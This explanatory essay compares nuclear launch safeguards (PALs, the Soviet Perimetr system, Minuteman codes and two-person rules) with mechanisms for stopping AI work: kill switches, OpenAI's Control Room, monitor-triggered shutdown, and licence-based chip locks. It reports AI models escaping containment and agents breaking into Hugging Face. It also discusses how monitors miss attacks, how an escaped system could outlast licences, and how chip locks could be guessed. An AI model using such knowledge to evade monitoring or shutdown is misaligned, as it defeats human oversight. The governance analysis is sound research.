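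Perimetr was therefore a way to release a locked force under set conditions. The leaders kept the missiles locked and, in an emergency, handed over the missing part of the key in case they died. Podvig similarly writes that the preliminary command makes a launch physically possible, "presumably by removing some safety locks".

No leader alone could give permission to use nuclear weapons. According to Ryabikhin, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase, and permission requires a code from at least two of them. Podvig adds that the designers deliberately denied the Soviet leader sole authority and that, as he understands it, nobody could skip the preliminary command.

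Western writers sometimes claim that the Soviet Union never had PALs. The codes that Blair describes don't disprove this, because they seem to have worked at the level of the missile and its launch system rather than in the warhead, which makes them more like American system coded control. But they do contradict the broader idea that Soviet crews could fire whenever they liked.

The Soviet military also had less need for locks early in the Cold War, because the state kept custody of the weapons. Sovietologist's *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a “Doomsday Machine”* (2009) points out that the state planned to release them to the forces only in a crisis. This arrangement became impractical once missiles had to stand ready in their silos with warheads attached, and codes could then partly replace it.

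### Did a person make the final decision?

According to Blair's 1993 article, people do very little once the General Staff has activated the system. A small team must be at the radio station to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is "totally automated". Electronic devices detect the explosions and the loss of contact, then form and transmit the order, and the command rockets launch automatically.

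Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who served 30 years in the rocket forces and the General Staff and helped build Perimetr. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision. He told Thompson that once there were explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word. He also said that before 1985 Soviet designers had proposed several systems that needed no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman also describes duty officers making the decision.

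A Soviet document supports Yarynich. In *Dr. Strangelove Meets Reality* (2006), Podvig published part of a 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department responsible for the arms industry. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. His complaint suggests that they probably hadn't adopted it by then. The memo can't show what happened after 1985, but it is better evidence than recollections from decades later.

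Podvig concluded in 2006 that the Soviet Union had never built the automatic machine, and that Perimetr was only a communication system that people often mistook for it. When a reader asked about this, he replied that Perimetr "did not and does not have" an automatic response. By 2026 he had qualified this position, writing that the launch rules would in principle allow the system to run without human input after the preliminary command, and that this capability existed in the 1980s. He thinks the memo shows that the Soviet Union did not operate it that way.

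Some of this disagreement is about names. Podvig uses "Perimetr" for the command rockets and their radio links, and treats "Dead Hand" as a loose label for the whole Soviet approach to retaliation. Thompson uses "Perimetr" for the whole system, including the sensors and the bunker. *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and “Dead Hand”*, another post on the blog about the Russian military, summarizes a newspaper article in which the retired colonel Mikhail Timoshenko wrote that "Dead Hand" was one component of Perimetr and that the system made decisions independently. Timoshenko gave no sign of having worked on it.

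Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimetr and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a newspaper for rocket force veterans that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. As Khodorkovsky explains the terms, a person still makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, the sequence can continue without human involvement after the leadership has activated the system and the conditions have been met. Khalin was describing what the equipment can do, which doesn't establish that Russia has ever selected the automatic mode.

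Khodorkovsky calls the difference between the modes enormous because a person can hesitate and recheck the information. Podvig thinks it matters much less in a reserve bunker. He asks whether it makes any difference if an officer follows instructions to turn a key when a red light comes on, or if the light's signal goes straight to the circuit.

Thompson similarly suggested to Yarynich that anyone in the officer's position would launch, alone underground with a checklist and surrounded by evidence that an enemy had just destroyed his country and everyone he knew. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

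In one real case, which Podvig takes from Yarynich's book on nuclear command and Khodorkovsky dates to the 1970s, Soviet officers refused to follow a command automatically. The rocket forces' central command post sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the command as an error. This is encouraging, but those officers were at peace and had good reason to find the message odd. In the Perimetr bunker, everything the crew could see would suggest war. Human judgment is most valuable when people can check their instruments against independent information, and Perimetr was designed for a situation in which most of those checks would be unavailable.

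For this reason Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. According to Ryabikhin, Soviet designers originally planned to let early-warning satellite operators judge the situation from a visual display, but later removed that channel. They argued that experts had written and repeatedly tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. The system raised the threat level automatically, though an operator could still argue through a separate channel that a warning was false.

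Ryabikhin also mentions an unconfirmed claim that Perimetr's central component runs on artificial intelligence software. The known sequence would not require it, because a few fixed rules about explosions and dead communication lines would be enough.

### A reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the main purpose of Perimetr was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Suppose radar picks up something that might be an American attack or a flock of geese. A leader who believes an attack would destroy any chance of retaliating has a strong reason to fire before it lands. If he trusts Perimetr, he can switch it on and wait, because the system will stand down if the signal was geese, and retaliation will follow a real attack even if he is dead.

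The argument has a sound technical basis, because a nuclear explosion on one's own territory is much easier to confirm than a missile launch on another continent. Podvig reaches a similar conclusion from Khromov's notes. He thinks the system could probably have coped with an accidental launch of a few missiles without firing back, because the leaders didn't have to do anything irreversible until warheads had exploded. He also thinks two famous false alarms were less dangerous than most people believe. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false, and in 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. According to Podvig, nobody would have launched on an early-warning alert alone.

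But Khromov's notes also weaken Thompson's version. If Soviet procedure already ruled out launching on a warning, Perimetr was not needed to prevent it, though it could have made the procedure easier to follow. A leader who expects to lose everything by waiting will find it hard to wait, and a dependable backup removes much of that pressure. This seems the most plausible form of the argument, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from Soviet insiders speaking after the Cold War, some of whom had helped build the system, and neither Thompson nor Podvig cites a case of a leader holding back because Perimetr existed.

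A guaranteed order is also of little use without missiles to receive it. General Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of the Russian rocket forces from 1994 to 1996, made this point in a 2018 interview quoted in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. By the time Perimetr was working, he said, "we will already have few means remaining". He concluded that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to adopt a doctrine of striking first. Another Russian commentator called this conclusion premature because any such deployment was a long way off. Yesin's reasoning still shows the limit of the restraint argument, because someone who doubts that enough missiles will survive has a reason to fire early, however reliable the command rockets are.

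Blair also saw a danger of accidental launch in keeping such a system on alert. He thought the risk was impossible to know, but wrote that it "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis". A crisis is also when the leaders would be most likely to activate Perimetr to give themselves time.

### Can a secret system deter anyone?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy life on Earth if the country is attacked, but hasn't yet told anyone about it. Strangelove points out that the machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists.

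The same objection applies to Perimetr. Thompson found no evidence that senior members of the Reagan administration knew about it, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of that period, told him he had never heard of it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was new, had not heard of it either. The United States, by contrast, told the Soviet Union about its own backup, a command aircraft that could send launch orders if the ground command posts were gone.

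Thompson gives three explanations for the secrecy. The Soviet military was secretive by habit, it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and it had not built Perimetr mainly to deter the United States. The last explanation only partly answers Strangelove's objection. A secret Perimetr could calm the Soviet leaders who knew about it, but it could not persuade an American president that a decapitation strike would fail. Anyone in Washington who was considering such a strike would have had a false reason to think it might work.

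Some Soviet officials understood this. Belyakov proposed in a memo that the leadership notify the adversary when it activated the automatic system, and Podvig notes the resemblance to the film. By 2009, Yarynich thought that publicizing Perimetr could give it a second use as an ordinary deterrent, and that keeping quiet about it made future crises riskier.

Russian state media now publicise Perimetr's purpose, which the Soviet Union kept secret. In *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of the Russian "Perimetr" System* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026), the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok tells the state news service Vesti that an enemy may hope to escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leaders, and that Perimetr exists so that this can never happen.

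### Still on duty

Timoshenko wrote that Russia took Perimetr off combat duty in June 1995 at American insistence. Later statements contradict him. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimetr existed and was still on combat duty. Yesin said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, but disclosed nothing about its condition.

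The most detailed recent evidence concerns Object 1335, the bunker in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), part of a joint investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, used Russian military purchasing records to trace deliveries to the site between 2018 and 2024. These included enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Danwatch reported that analysts had believed the site dormant for decades.

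Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade, but rejects the word "reactivated". He is certain from the chronology on the unit's poster that the bunker was operating before the work and had never shut down. He also sees no sign that its function has changed. Lewis, quoted in *Russia Has Modernized the Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System “Perimetr”* (Esina, 2026), attributes the upgrade to Russian concern about growing American capabilities. Podvig thinks a command system that can survive an attack is a normal part of any nuclear force and needs no special explanation.

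Esina's article appeared in the Russian government's newspaper, but it relays the foreign investigation and is not an official confirmation. The same caution applies to another Vesti report, Belkin's *Expert Kazakov* (2026), in which the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov says that Perimetr has always run around the clock. On 4 December 2026 the Belarusian state newspaper's *Insurance against apocalypse* called the system's existence "a confirmed fact". The hardware is still changing. Khodorkovsky reports that Russia planned to have a new command rocket, the Sirena-M, by 2025. It uses the Yars, the mobile missile that carries many of Russia's warheads.

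## How AI chips could be made to stop, and which nuclear design each method resembles

AI companies can already stop work on computers they run themselves. A lock that stays with the chip, as a PAL stays with its warhead, exists only in paper designs and small laboratory prototypes.

### Stopping a job by central order

The simplest method is a kill signal, an order from an operator that ends a named job (one piece of work that a group of chips is doing). Companies already sell such switches for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs to continue.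 It does not shut down the chips, which can keep working for other customers.

A kill signal is only useful if someone sends it and it takes effect. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of its restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed did not take effect, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

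By November OpenAI was using a central switch called Control Room. As OpenAI's *Control Room* explains, it connects every research job in which a model produces output, whether for training, testing or data processing. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the sequence in *OpenAI Deploys “Control Room” Control System* (2026):

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
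2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job needs output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software rejects the request, and the model produces nothing more.

A job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after Control Room withdraws its permission, because the system caches (temporarily stores) recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

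Control Room is a dead-man switch that operators can also trigger on purpose, because each job needs permission to continue. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service is back. Anyone who attacked Control Room to keep a dangerous job running would instead stop that job, along with every other frontier research job at the company. In effect, each job's permission is never much more than 35 seconds old.

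Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. But OpenAI owns the switch and controls the computers, so Control Room could not stop a copy of a model on someone else's hardware. It also stops a job only after a person or a monitor decides to stop it, and the 35 seconds are counted from that decision.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models already in use, looked for four abilities: slowing a customer's access, suspending a customer, retiring a version of a model, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found partial versions at Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Much of the evidence, however, is routine customer service. OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model, and Amazon helps them move to a newer one, but giving advance notice is nearly the opposite of an emergency stop.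 Anthropic's policy is closer to one, since it sets out when staff should slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

In August 2026, members of the US Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an “AI Kill Switch” bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic a response to many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes circuits that would slow AI work down only when necessary, at a level of the hardware the model cannot reach. Most earlier proposals for controls in chips were meant to stop people who should not have the hardware, while this one treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. Control Room's default also helps against that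 threat, because a model that disabled the switch would cut off its own output.

### Shutting down when a monitor detects a problem

A central shutdown order may be delayed while someone decides whether to give it. OpenAI wants to avoid that delay in the worst cases, and Axios quotes its goal of “fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues”. Axios describes an arrangement in which an AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity.

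One trigger for stopping AI training is already automatic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarizes them in *OpenAI Publishes Safety Measures for AI in Development in Three Stages* (2026). Models are trained without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, training stops without waiting for a person.

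Like the explosion sensors described in accounts of Perimetr, this method reacts to a sign that something has happened, whereas a dead-man switch reacts to the absence of a sign. Unlike an officer in the Perimetr bunker, a responder at an AI company can read the logs, question colleagues and look at what the agent did, so 30 minutes of human judgment can improve the decision. However, a dangerous job may run during those 30 minutes.

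An automatic stop also fails if monitoring misses the event that should trigger it. Axios, citing Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reports that Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on them in 10 trials. Half escaped detection every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only 8. The evaluation group METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

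More encouragingly, OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's test because OpenAI already knew what had happened and what to look for.

### A licence that runs out

If the chips are in a stranger's warehouse, neither a central order nor a monitor helps, so the control has to be in the chip. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that need a valid licence to work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a minimal design that would need no new hardware, only an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

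The licence is a small file with a number of permitted clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. A regulator signs it with a secret key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A modern AI chip goes through roughly 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, so this licence would last for about a week of continuous use. The chip handles it as follows:

1. When it starts up, the chip looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents without power.
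2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number would not be). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter goes down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it displays an error message and does no more calculations.

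Checking the chip's identity in the file stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one licence, and checking the serial number stops them from using the same licence forever.

Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they closely approximate running time. A chip could instead measure energy or the amount of data it moves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests tracking several quantities to make tampering harder.

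Designers also have to choose what happens at zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. That would make a single stolen chip nearly worthless. But someone with 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 at full speed, so the scheme would severely slow a large owner without stopping them.

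Each licence in Petrie's design covers an amount of work, and the chip never checks a date, so an owner can save a licence and use it a year later. Petrie calls this stockpiling and warns that it could let owners keep running their chips after a regulator had stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before signing new ones. Lawful owners, however, lose any allowance left in the counter when they turn the chip off.

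The chip doesn't need a network connection to check a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that owners of isolated chips could renew their licences when a connection is available or have them delivered physically, though enforcement would be slower. In the simplest version that Petrie describes, the owner emails a list of chip identities to the regulator and loads the signed files that come back.

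For the firmware version to work, a chip must reject unsigned firmware, prevent its owner from reinstalling an older version without the lock, and have some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these conditions, but they don't specify how much of that memory is free. The chip could record each used licence by permanently burning a tiny fuse, but it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days on average, so a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

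In 2024 Petrie estimated that a developer could build a first version in three months and that, in the best case, the system could be in use within a year. Petrie thought the system was probably simpler than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Petrie also warned that firmware alone would leave the chip open to physical attacks.

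### Thousands of locks on one chip

With a firmware lock, anyone who gets around a single check can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a small function that the chip needs. One might add numbers, while another sends data left or right based on the first digit of its address. When a block stops, its part of the calculation goes wrong and spoils the result.

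In most computer security, an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the embedded off-switch reverses this advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

Every block has its own counter, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get an allowance, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them, usually through the owner, to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use. This authorizer signs a licence for each nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature and the nonce and, if both are right, adds the allowance to its counter. The counter then drops by one with every operation, and the function stops when the counter reaches zero.

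The nonce prevents replay, in which someone records a valid licence and uses it again. The firmware design prevents replay by keeping a record of which licences the chip has used, so it fails if an attacker can restore the memory to an earlier state. A security block with a random nonce needs no such record, because an old licence contains an old nonce and the block rejects it.

An old licence would work again only if a nonce happened to repeat. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, receiving two licences a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licences. A nonce of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. (Petrie gives 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

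A PAL code is much easier to reuse than a licence. It opens the lock every time until someone changes it, so a person who overhears it can use it later. An overheard licence won't work on any other block, or on the same block once it has a new nonce. The chip also contains no secret worth stealing, because it stores only a public key. The authorizer holds the secret key, and Petrie leaves open who the authorizer would be.

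Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 400 million, or half of one per cent of the number in an H100. Petrie considers other drawbacks more serious. The blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop lawful users from using the chip. The chip would also send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which may worry operators of data centres that keep their machines off the internet to prevent leaks.

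If every block used the same signature method, a mathematical weakness in that method would open all of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In this type, the block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret binary digits, and each licence must repeat the 50 digits that the nonce specifies. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper could have seen as many as half of the digits. Petrie estimates that guessing the unseen digits in a new licence would then take about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or a year at one attempt per second.

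That estimate assumes that the attacker has to keep working on the same nonce. If each wrong guess produces a new nonce, the attacker already knows any given digit half the time and guesses it correctly half of the remaining time. The chance of getting all 50 digits right is then (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and the expected time falls to about three weeks. Blocks of this type could still usefully supplement the others, but their security depends heavily on how they handle wrong guesses.

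### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated both embedded off-switches and remote disabling as “requires R&D”, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It rated licences that build on the security features in today's commercial chips somewhat higher, as achievable in the near term, though not against a government with physical access to the hardware. It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work began at the end of 2026, coverage would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

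*WADJET*, a newer paper from November 2026, goes a little beyond those ratings. It presents a working gate in front of a small accelerator that multiplies matrices, the main operation in AI models. The gate accepts only jobs that an authority has sealed with its key. The team built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Data travels directly between the accelerator and memory, so the gate has to handle only the job instructions.

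The prototype shows that a circuit can enforce permission for each job, but it is far from ready for a data centre. It runs at 125 million cycles a second, less than a tenth of the speed of a modern AI chip. Its security also depends on trusting the program that installs the key, a stand-in for secure start-up software. The gate checks jobs with the same secret key the authority uses to seal them, so a thief who extracted the key could approve jobs. The public-key blocks in Petrie's design would prevent this. The team did not measure how long the authority takes to seal and deliver a job, a delay that would matter if thousands of chips were waiting.

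There is also a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions. This is good evidence that companies can issue chip licences and that customers will tolerate them. It is little help in judging how well such a licence would resist the attacker Petrie has in mind, a secret project with a billion dollars and expert engineers.

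Advocates of a pause in AI development tend to be more optimistic. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a “Compute Pause Button” that would combine licences with a fixed limit on the number of calculations in a training run. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist, but concede that some are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need modified hardware. It is fair to say that credible mechanisms exist for suspending a cloud customer's account or stopping a company's own jobs, but a lock inside the chip is better described as not ready to deploy.

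### Five designs side by side

The methods differ most in how they behave when something goes wrong with the messages. In this comparison, the kill signal works alone, without Control Room's permission requirement, and Perimetr is already active.

| Design | What silence does | What a valid message does | What jamming achieves | What a forged message achieves | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
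| PAL | Leaves a locked weapon locked | Makes it possible to arm the weapon | Can keep an authorized crew from getting the code | Unlocks the weapon for the wrong person | Unauthorized nuclear explosion |
| Activated Perimetr | After nuclear explosions, moves launch authority to the bunker | Contact from the General Staff keeps authority there; a launch order fires missiles | Cutting the leaders' lines meets one condition for launch; blocking the command rockets can prevent it | False contact can hold back retaliation; a false order with the right codes can fire missiles | Mistaken nuclear launch |
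| Kill signal | Leaves the hardware running | Stops the job or the chip | Keeps a dangerous job running | Stops lawful work | Dangerous AI system keeps running |
| Expiring licence | Stops the chip once its allowance runs out | Lets the chip run for another limited amount | Stops lawful users after a delay | Keeps unauthorized chips running | Chips that people depend on stop together, or a dangerous system runs on forged licences |
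| Automatic shutdown on a detected anomaly | Leaves the job running if no alarm arrives | An alarm stops the job | Blocks the alarm, so the job continues | A false alarm stops lawful work | Monitor misses a dangerous system |

An expiring licence responds to a loss of communication, roughly as Perimetr does, but it responds by locking the chip, as a PAL locks a weapon. Calling it a “Dead Hand for AI” is therefore badly misleading about the risk. If an enemy cuts the lines to Moscow during a nuclear attack, missiles may be launched, whereas a licensed chip that is cut off sits idle and can start again when a new licence arrives.

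Besides silence, Perimetr needs prior activation, a nuclear explosion and, most probably, a human decision before it launches. A licensed chip stops on silence alone, because its rule is always active and nobody has to make a decision at that moment. A long cable fault in peacetime would therefore shut down licensed chips but would not trigger Perimetr. Designers can accept that a licence is much easier to trigger by accident only because stopping chips does far less harm than launching missiles.

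An expiring licence also only partly resembles a PAL, because a PAL has no timer. A locked weapon stays locked if no code arrives, but an unlocked one stays unlocked until someone locks it again. An expiring licence is more like a PAL that relocks itself after a certain amount of use. This helps against theft, because a chip stolen while running will eventually stop. But lawful owners need the authorizer's cooperation for as long as they use the chip, whereas a PAL can go for years without anyone entering a code.

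Stopping a chip can still do harm, for instance if a hospital relies on it. Even so, the licence does not resemble Perimetr, which moves closer to using a weapon when it loses contact.

A kill signal resembles neither nuclear design. When no message arrives, a PAL keeps its weapon locked and Perimetr may move towards a launch, but a chip that depends on a kill signal keeps running. The main danger is therefore that a shutdown order fails to arrive or take effect, as in OpenAI's September incident. Automatic shutdown has the same weakness in its basic form, since there may be no alarm either because the model is behaving well or because the monitor is broken. Designers can fix this by treating a missing report from the monitor as an alarm, which makes the monitor part of a dead-man switch.

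Control Room fits best in the row for expiring licences, even though its operators use it to send stop orders. OpenAI can stop work quickly by sending an order, and work also stops by default if the system fails. That default is safe, but it means a single breakdown can halt all of the company's frontier research. The design is practical because the switch and the chips are on the same company's network, where software can renew a permission every few seconds.

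A regulator dealing with chips in unknown places could not renew permissions that often. If each chip received two licences a day, it could run for up to 12 hours after the regulator stopped signing them. If each licence lasted 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, as in Petrie's example, it could run for about a week. An AI system that had escaped its operators could do a lot in that time, so expiring licences are better suited to enforcing a lasting ban on a dangerous way of building AI than to shutting a system down quickly.

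## Who holds the codes, and who can bypass the rule

### Eight zeros

A lock on a weapon or a chip restrains only the people who don't have the code. The best-known lock whose operators had the code all along is the one on the Minuteman, the long-range missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since 1962. Crews of two officers control the missiles from buried launch control centres and must unlock, or "enable", a missile before it will respond to a launch command. The code for this step unlocks the missile rather than the warhead, so this is a form of system coded control and not strictly a PAL.

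Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who first described Perimetr in public, maintained that the code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. He wrote about this in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), after asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on these missiles. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, Blair alleged that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one.

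Press reports revived the story in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), it added that a launch takes two separate processes, first enabling the missile and then commanding it from two launch control centres, with codes that the centres do not store.

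Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 shows an enable panel with eight small numbered dials and gives 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for a crew member to turn a switch on this panel to ENABLE, but none for receiving a code or moving the dials. The March 1978 checklist does have such a step. Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in the series, which goes back to 1962.

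His strongest evidence is the declassified 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force. It describes a programme called Rivet Save, for which SAC had to take the enable code out of the launch control centres (LCCs) to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability". A new panel would unlock the missiles only after the crew dialled in a code that arrived with the launch order.

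These documents settle the dispute in Blair's favour on the most important security question, whether crews needed an outside code to unlock the missiles. If a centre had an independent launch capability before 1977, its crew did not need one. The military's description of codes held elsewhere fits only the period after the change.

The evidence for the zeros themselves is good but less direct. The manual gives them as the normal setting. Blair cites the missing step and the memories of former crew members, including his own, as evidence that the setting stayed at zeros during a launch. Even if the zeros were only a resting position and equipment behind the panel supplied the real code, as a defender of the Air Force could argue, the crew would still have obtained that code by turning a switch, so the missiles would have been no safer.

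SAC changed the system mainly to save money. With fewer crews, each would have to go on duty more often, so as some relief SAC decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. Rivet Save cut the number of crew members by a third and shortened a tour of duty from 36 hours to 24, according to Nuclear Companion, and the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* dates the new 24-hour shift at one South Dakota base to July 1977. With one officer asleep, nobody was watching the other, so SAC needed a technical barrier instead. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, attributes the introduction of real codes to Blair blowing the whistle to Congress, but the SAC history and Blair's own 2015 account both point to the staffing plan.

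Eight dials allow 100 million combinations, which would have slowed down an intruder, but the crew knew the setting and could open the lock without an order. After 1977, crews received the code only as part of a launch order, so an officer without an order could no longer open the lock. The change also meant that a crew couldn't carry out a genuine order if the part of the message with the code failed to arrive.

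That possibility was one reason commanders had resisted locks, but Bellovin thinks much of the resistance was political, because senior generals considered Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal. Yet the codes on missiles at home were meant to restrain launch crews, not senior officers, who had access to them. A president who imposes a rule on reluctant commanders still depends on them to choose the code, and nobody in Washington would notice a bad choice without asking to see the panel.

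Bomber crews also set locks to zero, but for a better reason. Blair (2014) explains in *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, that PALs protected bombs in storage at air bases. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they zeroed out these PALs and relied instead on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. The Minuteman had no second coded lock.

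### Two officers, two crews

Before Rivet Save, the Minuteman's main protection was the two-person rule. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* reported that the launch keys were in a red box that opened only with two combinations, one known to each officer. The keyholes were 12 feet apart, and the officers had to turn both keys at once.

Bellovin has read that launch officers everywhere independently found a way for one person to turn both keys. An officer could fasten a spoon to the far key, tie a string to the spoon, and pull the string while turning the near key. The modern procedure looks harder to cheat. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes a key and three switches that the crew must turn simultaneously.

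Splitting a code between two people leaves each of them with less to guess. If each person knows half of a four-digit combination, as with some early PALs, either of them has only 100 possibilities left to try, which takes less than 17 minutes at ten seconds a try. Modern cryptography can avoid this weakness by dividing a key into shares that reveal nothing about the whole until enough people combine them.

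The Minuteman also requires agreement between crews, so an officer who used a spoon to turn both keys in one centre still couldn't launch alone. Five launch centres control a squadron of fifty missiles. When the two officers in one centre turn their keys, they send a "launch vote", and Wiese writes that a launch takes votes from two crews. The same system protects positive control, because several centres can override one that tries to block a valid launch.

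An attack that destroyed four of the five centres would leave the surviving crew one vote short of a launch. According to Blair's review, the designers covered this case with a timer. A single vote launches all fifty missiles after a delay of at least 30 minutes, unless another crew vetoes it. Without a veto, the launch goes ahead whether the other crews are dead or have simply done nothing.

Blair thought living crews might well stay silent. In remarks that Arms Control Wonk (2008) published, he mentioned confusion, negligence, sabotage, officers who pull the circuit breakers on their alarms to nap, and officers who fall asleep on watch. Since 1977 a lone crew has also needed the unlock code from outside. Before then, according to Blair, two officers acting together had the code and needed only the other four crews to do nothing.

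### Copies of the codes, and deputies who can use them

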